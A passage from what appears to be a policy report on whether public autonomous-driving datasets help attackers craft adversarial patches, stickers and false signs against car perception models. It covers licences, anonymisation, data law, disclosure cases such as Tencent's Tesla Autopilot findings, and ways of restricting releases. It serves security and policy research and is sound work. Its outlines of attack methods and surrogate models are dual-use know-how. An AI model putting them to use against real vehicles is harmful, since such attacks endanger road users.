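NVIDIA presents its dataset as useful for research, but the licence allows use "solely for your internal development of autonomous vehicles" and driver-assistance systems. That would cover a carmaker testing its own detector against adversarial patches, but probably not a university group attacking someone else's detector.

NVIDIA also counts the dataset's output, benchmark results and performance data as confidential. Read literally, this rule would stop researchers from publishing an attack success rate measured on the recordings, or evidence that a defence works. NVIDIA may never enforce it against academics, but a cautious university might avoid the dataset anyway.

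NVIDIA's terms discourage public attack studies, which would be especially useful for data that carmakers can use in their products. From a security point of view, the terms restrict the wrong people, because an attacker who keeps the results secret breaks no confidentiality rule.

NVIDIA describes the licence inconsistently. According to the main dataset's page, the licence allows both commercial and non-commercial use. NVIDIA's *CASCADE*, a set of written annotations for 2,066 of the clips, has a licence with the same name, but NVIDIA describes that one as for non-commercial research only. Either the company uses one name for two texts, or one of the descriptions is wrong.

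NVIDIA reviews each request for CASCADE individually, while users of the labelled subset of recordings only have to log in and accept the terms. NVIDIA's page for that subset showed 2,861 downloads in one month. CASCADE contains no video, so the stricter procedure applies to the data least useful to an attacker.

### Blurred faces and number plates

Fong and colleagues explain how they anonymised nuScenes. They trained a detector for people and number plates on public datasets and set it to blur too much rather than too little. To reduce the search area, they projected the labelled 3D boxes onto each image and looked for faces and plates only inside them. They then blurred the faces and plates they found and provided a form for reporting any that the detector had missed.

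The 1,000 nuImages pictures with the largest pedestrians were checked by hand, and about 50 were removed because the people were too close to the camera.

Other publishers describe their methods in less detail. Waymo promises only "reasonable care" in its privacy notice, although its *FAQ* gives the impression that it blurs every face and licence plate. NVIDIA likewise refers to reasonable efforts and requires users to report insufficiently anonymised recordings. NVIDIA and Argoverse forbid users to identify people in the data.

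Blurring protects the people in the recordings but probably does little to hinder an attack. A US number plate measures about 30 by 15 cm, and the rear of a typical car about 1.8 by 1.5 m, so blurring the plate changes less than 2% of the car's rear. A detector can still learn from the car's shape, lights and windows. Signs and lane markings are unaffected unless the software blurs them by mistake.

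### What publishers hold back

| Missing information | Dataset | Reason given | Likely effect on an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for the test set | KITTI, Waymo | Scoring entries to a benchmark | Small, since the training labels are public |
| Blind-spot lidar recordings | nuScenes | Poor data quality | Less information about objects close to the car |
| All lidar recordings | nuImages | Unreliable alignment with the cameras | No use against models that combine sensors |
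| Camera images | Waymo Motion | None | No pictures in which to insert an object |
| Make and model of the lidars | Waymo | None | Harder to simulate or buy the same sensor |
| Whether a person or software was driving | Waymo | None | Harder to imitate Waymo's planner |
| Most of the company's recordings | Waymo | None | A surrogate trained on far less data |

None of these publishers gives security as a reason for its terms. Those that give a reason cite privacy, data quality or a fair benchmark. KITTI's *Privacy Policy*, for example, mentions the hidden test labels only as part of its service for comparing algorithms. Waymo also limits how often a team can submit test-set results, normally to three times in 30 days for each task. This keeps competitors from adjusting a model to the hidden labels, but it doesn't restrict attacks on a surrogate model.

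Waymo may withhold so much data because of competition. Its licence already forbids rivals to use the data in their vehicles, so the company has a clear commercial interest in releasing no more than it needs to. The expense of hosting and labelling recordings could be another reason. Waymo may also have unpublished security concerns.

Some of the missing information would help an attacker. In the Motion Dataset, Waymo replaces the camera images with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computed from the images. An attacker can't paste a patch into an embedding, and would need the original network to compute how a patch would change it. But Waymo provides ordinary images in its Perception and End-to-End datasets, so this hinders only attackers who need the Motion Dataset's larger collection of scenes.

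Waymo's lidar details are probably easier to recover. The company describes its sensors only as one mid-range and four short-range lidars, but it releases their calibration and point clouds, from which an attacker could estimate the spacing of the laser beams well enough to add a simulated object. Fong and colleagues name the exact lidar, cameras and radars used for nuScenes, so an attacker would not need to estimate these details. The dataset also includes the information needed to place each recording on a world map, so an attacker could visit the same street.

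Waymo does not label which recordings show its software driving and which show a person, so it tells users not to judge the performance of real vehicles from the data. A surrogate model trained on the End-to-End dataset to copy Waymo's planner would learn partly from human drivers, so its choices could differ from the robotaxi's even if its perception were similar.

Some companies do not release their driving data. Fong and colleagues report that the Bosch Street Dataset is not available to the general public, although it is more than 100 times larger than other datasets with 4D radar, which also measures height. Another radar dataset, from the company Astyx, became unavailable after a takeover. Withdrawing a dataset stops new downloads from the publisher but does not erase existing copies.

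### Legal limits in Europe, China and the United States

The main laws on sharing road data concern privacy, national security and mapping. They can reduce the data available to an attacker, though they were not designed to prevent adversarial attacks.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers recordings in which a person can be identified, for example by a face or number plate. A publisher needs a legal basis to release such recordings, and sending them to many countries outside Europe requires further safeguards. The regulation does not apply to truly anonymous data, which gives publishers a strong reason to blur faces and number plates. About half of NVIDIA's clips come from 24 EU countries, and its licence requires users to help the company honour the rights of people in the recordings.

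The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives people access to data from connected products they use, including cars. It does not require a company to publish recordings from its research fleet. A user and the company holding the data can agree to restrict access or sharing if it would undermine the product's legally required security and seriously endanger people. This exception comes closer to the concern about attacks than anything in the five licences, but it applies to a different kind of data release.

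China controls the export of driving data more strictly. Under rules on car data that took effect in October 2021, "important data" include video from outside the vehicle that shows faces or number plates, and geographic data about sensitive places such as military areas. Companies must store such data in China and pass a government security assessment before sending them abroad. In 2022, the natural resources ministry clarified that recording coordinates, images and point clouds with intelligent vehicles can count as surveying, which requires a licence. Foreign companies generally have to work with a licensed Chinese firm.

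Some Chinese road data are public despite these rules. Fong and colleagues list ApolloScape, from 2018, and TJ4DRadSet, a radar dataset recorded in a Chinese city. But none of the five datasets compared above was recorded in China, so they would be less useful to an attacker targeting models trained mainly on data from Chinese roads.

The United States has no general federal privacy law comparable to the GDPR, although states such as California have their own. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has restricted transactions that would give China, Russia and several other countries access to large amounts of sensitive personal data, including biometric identifiers and the precise locations of people's devices. Street recordings with blurred faces would mostly fall outside these categories. A Commerce Department rule from January 2025 restricts Chinese and Russian technology in connected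 cars sold in the United States, but it does not cover the release of driving datasets.

US export controls and sanctions also appear in the licences. NVIDIA forbids exports to places such as Iran, North Korea and Russia, and to military users. Argoverse refers more generally to export regulations. Waymo's competition rules bar residents of sanctioned countries and employees of certain Chinese companies from winning prizes, but these rules don't apply to downloading the data.

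## Disclosure of attacks and the argument over restricting data

Security researchers who find a flaw in a product usually tell its maker privately and wait, often about 90 days, before publishing, so the maker can release a fix. This practice, known as coordinated or responsible disclosure, developed around software bugs. It fits adversarial attacks less well, because a perception model has no faulty line of code to correct. The carmaker may have to retrain the model, and the new version may have other weaknesses.

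### Telling the carmaker

Wang and colleagues' hiding attacks on traffic signs worked in only two of 30 combinations. They told the manufacturers of all four cars about their results, including the makers of the three cars that no attack had fooled. They had also placed the altered signs where nobody could see them from a public road.

The researchers named five car models without saying which four they tested, which they describe as the minimum anonymity needed to protect the companies. They were more open about their method, promising to put their own code and data online.

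Hiding the names protects the companies' reputations and may slow an attacker looking for a vulnerable car. But people who drive one of the five models can't learn from the paper whether their car is C2, the one that missed some of the altered STOP signs. Wang and colleagues do not report whether C2's manufacturer fixed the problem. With an ordinary software bug, the maker usually announces the fix and its version number, so owners can check whether they have it.

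### Tencent and Tesla

In 2019, Keen Security Lab, a security group at the Chinese technology company Tencent, published three findings about Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, along with Tesla's replies. The table summarises the lab's paper, *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*.

| Finding | Tesla's reply |
|---|---|
| An adversarial image switched on the automatic wipers | The image was on a TV right in front of the windscreen, which drivers would not encounter; not a safety or security issue |
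| Stickers on the road led the car into the oncoming lane | Not a real-world concern, because drivers can take over at any time and should be ready to |
| After breaking into the car's software, the group steered the car with a wireless gamepad | Updates in 2017 and 2018 had already fixed the main vulnerability |

Tesla treated the break-in as a vulnerability to fix. It did not mention a fix for the other two findings, in which the software worked as designed but misread what the camera recorded.

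Tesla's argument about the stickers depends on an attentive driver. In the openpilot simulations, many accidents happened even when a simulated driver stepped in. A robotaxi has no driver, so its operator could not make Tesla's argument.

Tencent Keen Security Lab reported that the stickers in its test caused the car to enter the oncoming lane. But Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated the false lanes in real driving conditions. Both accounts could be right if the lab tested the car away from traffic.

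InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* quotes Tesla as praising the group's effort but ruling its report ineligible for the company's bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Experts cited in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* also considered the attack outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles. At least in 2019, then, a researcher who fooled a car's perception without breaking into its software could not count on a reward or a fix.

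### What withheld code costs

Researchers sometimes keep an attack's code private to prevent misuse, which makes the result hard to check. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild three attacks with advice from the original researchers. The table compares success rates on the same surrogate models and at the same distances.

| Attack | Original rate | Rebuilt rate |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 63.5% | 60.5% |
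| SIB | 60.5% | 84.5% |
| FTE | 98.8% | 98.7% |

Wang and colleagues think the differences probably come from settings and from the real-world images used to make the patterns robust. They say an exact copy was impossible without the code.

Even if a rebuilt pattern fools the surrogate as often as the original did, the two can transfer differently, because one may rely on weaknesses that other models share and the other on quirks of the surrogate. The original FTE study reported success on a production car, but the rebuilt version failed on all four cars. The rebuilt patterns may have been worse at transferring, or the original car may have been easier to fool. Nobody outside the original team can tell which, since neither the code nor the car's identity is public. The researchers behind the earlier production-car studies also confirmed to Wang and colleagues that they had tried each attack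 only once.

Defenders are also worse off, because a company that tests its model against a weak copy of an attack may conclude that the model is safer than it is.

Withholding code protects against people who can run a program but couldn't write it. It protects less against skilled attackers, as the successful rebuilding shows, though most attackers could not expect help from the original authors. Once a paper explains a method in enough detail for reviewers to judge it, much of the useful information is already public.

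### What vehicle security rules require

The main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Its current text includes amendments in force since 10 January 2025. The regulation applies in countries that have adopted it, including EU members, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not in the United States. Where it applies, a manufacturer can't sell a new type of car without approval under it.

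To get approval, the manufacturer needs a certified system for managing cybersecurity, and must renew the certificate at least every three years. The manufacturer must assess the risks to each type of vehicle, protect against them and test the protections. After sale, it must keep monitoring for attacks, deal with serious threats "within a reasonable timeframe" and report to the approval authority at least once a year. Its cybersecurity system must also remain in place after production ends, until the last vehicle of that type is off the road.

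An annex lists the threats that every manufacturer must consider. Most concern company servers, wireless communication, software updates and devices plugged into the car. None concerns machine learning, training data or published datasets. The closest entries are:

- a leak of vehicle data from company servers through unintended sharing, for example by an administrator's mistake
- interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors
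- manipulation of the information a sensor collects, with the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor

A company that publishes a dataset shares it on purpose, so the first entry doesn't apply. The third could arguably cover an altered road sign, although the sensor still records the sign accurately. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", so an approval authority could ask how a carmaker had assessed printed patches, or even its own data releases. But the regulation places these duties only on vehicle manufacturers, not on a university or chipmaker that publishes recordings.

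The industry's main engineering standard is ISO/SAE 21434, from August 2021. It covers a vehicle's electronic systems from concept to decommissioning, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). It sets requirements for managing risk but prescribes no particular technology, according to SAE International's *Road Vehicles* (2021). A company can follow it without testing its perception model against any specific attack.

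In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, Krzeszewski (2025), who chairs SAE's committee on vehicle cybersecurity engineering, expected work on the second edition to begin in 2026 and take at least three years. The planned edition keeps the present scope and excludes systems external to the vehicle, so it is unlikely to introduce rules on public datasets.

In *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis supported by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, Gao reviewed both documents as well as the UN regulation on automated lane keeping and the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles. None of the four covers adversarial attacks on perception in much detail. Gao also doubts that the standard's general risk assessment method captures how unpredictable such attacks are.

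The ENISA and JRC recommendations go much further on machine learning, but they are not binding. Dede and colleagues advise companies to assess the risks to AI components throughout their life, continuously check data and models, set security policies for suppliers and prepare for incidents. They also call for mandatory standards for reporting AI security incidents.

Their main worry about training data is tampering. They want companies to make sure that nobody has maliciously altered it, and they warn that developers often download trained models of uncertain origin. They also suggest rules on who may access driving data, but they do not treat publishing data as a security risk. Neither does the UN regulation or, as far as its published scope indicates, the ISO/SAE standard.

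Proposals listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, would extend the UN regulation to separately approved components and clarify how it applies to vehicles built in stages. The UK has proposed covering the risk of hackers attacking a vehicle through the company that operates it. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) describes a July proposal about vehicles that another company has modified. None of these proposals is about training data.

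On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles. A summary accompanying The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as the start date and mentions audits, continuous monitoring and data recording. These measures could give authorities more information about perception failures in robotaxis, whatever their cause.

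### The case for restriction

No company, regulator or research group appears to have argued publicly that driving datasets should stay private because of adversarial attacks. The case for restriction therefore has to draw on findings published for other reasons.

Public data make surrogate models easier to build, especially for sensors other than cameras. Dede and colleagues wrote in 2021 that research on attacks against lidar, radar and ultrasonic sensors had been less fruitful than research on camera images because standard datasets were scarce. Later lidar research used KITTI heavily, which fits this explanation. If scarcity slowed university researchers, it probably slowed other would-be attackers too. But Dede and colleagues also expected attacks on these sensors to improve as the devices became more widely available, and restricting datasets would not prevent that.

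A release is also practically impossible to undo, because other people keep their copies and any models they have trained, whereas a company that withholds a dataset can still release it later. When the risk is uncertain, this is a reason to wait for better evidence, although waiting also delays safety research.

Vehicles often last more than a decade, so a dataset published today may help someone in 2036 attack a car sold this year, using methods that don't exist yet. DiffSign's false signs worked on production cars after older hiding attacks had mostly failed. The two kinds of attack are not directly comparable, but the result makes it risky to assume that today's low transfer rates will last.

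A carmaker can retrain its model and send out an update, but only if it still exists and supports the car. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany asked a UN working group in May 2026 what happens to vehicle safety when a manufacturer closes and can no longer meet its duties after sale. The question was about safety rules in general, but it also applies to adversarial attacks.

### The case for openness

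Some people have argued for openness, though not in response to a security objection. Waymo's Drago Anguelov and Vijaysai Patnaik defended the company's 2019 dataset release as a way to help researchers who lacked good data. Dede and colleagues want closer links between industry and research centres and more sharing of knowledge about AI security, but they take no position on releasing datasets.

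Research on defences needs driving data as well. Large carmakers have their own, so restriction would mainly hurt universities, small companies and public bodies.

Public data also let outsiders check companies' claims. Dede and colleagues trained a sign detector on a public collection of German road images and then attacked it. A faint change to one image made it detect more than 100 signs where there were two. A change resembling a sticker made it classify a "keep right" sign as "priority road". Both attacks altered image files, so they don't show what would happen on a road. But the experiment shows that public agencies can study the problem without asking a carmaker for recordings.

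The case for restricting data is also weaker because attackers have alternatives. They can already design attacks on sign recognition without driving datasets, so restricting a new camera dataset would do little to prevent them. Synchronised camera and lidar recordings are harder to replace, but several datasets that contain them, including KITTI and nuScenes, are already widely available.

Transfer was also low in the test closest to this situation, in which Tu and colleagues designed a roof object using KITTI and then tried it on the company's own data. That result supports releasing data for now, but it also weakens the argument that released data helps defence research. If attacks transfer poorly because public recordings differ too much from a company's own, defences developed on public recordings may transfer poorly too.

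Supporters of openness can also point to the limited reach of physical attacks. Dede and colleagues rate the risk of an attack spreading from an altered sign to other vehicles as low, because the sign affects only cars that pass it. They also say the sign can be restored within hours of being noticed. A malicious software update, however, could reach a whole fleet. Still, one person could put the same pattern in many places, and a single crash could kill people before anyone noticed the sign.

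### When publication helps attackers more

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe proposed weighing such arguments by asking when publishing AI research helps people misuse it more than it helps others prevent misuse. In computer security, publishing a flaw often favours defenders, because it prompts the maker to write a patch that users can install quickly. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that publishing AI research will favour defenders too.

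They identify five factors. Their paper is about research findings, but the same questions make sense for data.

| Factor | Question for driving data | Which side it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual possession | Could attackers get something similar anyway? | Release, strongly for camera images and less so for synchronised lidar |
| Ability to absorb and apply | Can attackers turn the data into a working attack? | Release for now, because transfer is unreliable |
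| Resources for finding solutions | Will more people work on defences? | Release, but weakly |
| Availability of effective solutions | Does a good defence exist? | Unclear |
| Cost of spreading solutions | Can defences reach cars already on the road? | Restriction, especially for older cars |

The third factor is weaker than it may seem, because researchers have published far more attacks than defences. Attack papers can help defenders by revealing weaknesses, but only if carmakers act on them, and Tesla's replies in 2019 suggest that carmakers don't always see a need to.

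The fourth factor depends on the attack. Tu and colleagues' best defence worked well against their roof object, and emergency braking with its own sensor handled false distances much better than steering errors. No known defence stops all physical attacks.

Cars differ most from ordinary software on the last factor. A carmaker can send a retrained model to a recent car over the air, but some older cars have to be taken to a workshop, and many of those never will be. If the fix requires a second sensor, a software update isn't enough. Robotaxi companies are in a better position because they own their vehicles and can update or ground the whole fleet.

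These factors favour releasing ordinary camera images. The case for releasing synchronised recordings is weaker when they come from sensors that a company still uses, particularly if its vehicles are hard to update. The difference depends mostly on the second of these factors, which a company could measure.

### Options between full release and none

Companies don't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The table compares five other options.

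| Option | What it would stop | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | Anonymous downloads | Approved users who misuse or leak the data; models trained on it | Staff time, and exclusion of researchers without well-known employers |
| Delayed release | Attacks that need data matching the newest vehicles | Attacks on older vehicles still in use | Research on outdated material |
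| Data from retired sensors only | Close imitation of the current sensors | Weaknesses that carry over between sensors | Less useful defence research |
| Transfer test before release | Releases that would clearly help attackers | Attack methods invented later | Engineering work and track time |
| Bounties for perception attacks | Some weaknesses going unreported | Attackers who prefer not to report | Rewards, and staff to check the reports |

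Vetting users works best for data that have no public equivalent. It would also have to cover trained models, because an approved user could otherwise publish a detector trained on the recordings. Vetting also makes results harder to check, since anyone who wants to repeat an experiment must first get approval. NVIDIA already reviews individual requests for one set of annotations, so vetting is feasible, at least on a small scale.

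Delaying the release of driving data helps only if the vehicles change in the meantime. A robotaxi company that replaces its sensors every few years and updates its AI models often could publish three-year-old recordings at fairly little risk. The same delay would protect a privately owned car much less if it keeps its camera, and perhaps its original AI model, for 12 years.

Releasing data only from retired sensors assumes that attacks transfer less well between different hardware. Tu and colleagues' experiment could not separate this effect from that of the difference in location. If the assumption is correct, the restriction would also make the data less useful for defending current vehicles.

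A transfer test would measure the risk directly. The company would train a surrogate on the data it plans to release, design attacks on that surrogate and try them on its own private model. It would repeat the process with the best surrogate available from existing public data and weights. The difference is what the release would add:

added risk = S_new − S_public

S_new is the attack success rate on the company's model with the planned dataset, and S_public is the rate without it. S_public matters because an attack that already works with KITTI is a reason to fix the model rather than withhold new data.

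Tu and colleagues' roof object succeeded 49.76% of the time when they designed it with the company's data and full access to its detector, and 16.88% of the time when they designed it on KITTI. The difference, about 33 percentage points, is a rough upper limit on how much releasing the company's data could have raised this method's success rate. The real increase would probably have been much smaller, because an outsider would have had the data but not the detector.

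The company would also need enough trials. If none of n independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. That upper limit would be about 10% after 30 failures in a row, and lowering it to 1% would take about 300. Attacks made with the same method and tested on the same model aren't fully independent, so the actual limits would be higher. Much of the testing could use recordings or simulation, with only the most promising attacks tried on a track. Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours per car to test 14 signs three times each.

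No company appears to have published such a test. Publishing one could reassure outsiders, but it might also reveal how to attack the company's vehicles. The company could avoid this by giving the full results to an approval authority and publishing only the size of the added risk.

Bounties complement an open release because they encourage people who already have the data to report what they find, without restricting the data. They would have to cover physical attacks on perception explicitly, unlike the Tesla programme that turned down the Tencent report. A company would also need a rule for what counts as a valid finding, because almost any model will fail on some image. It could, for example, require a printed object that causes a dangerous manoeuvre in most of ten runs on a closed track. This requirement would exclude many small research groups without a test track, unless the company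 ran the final test itself.
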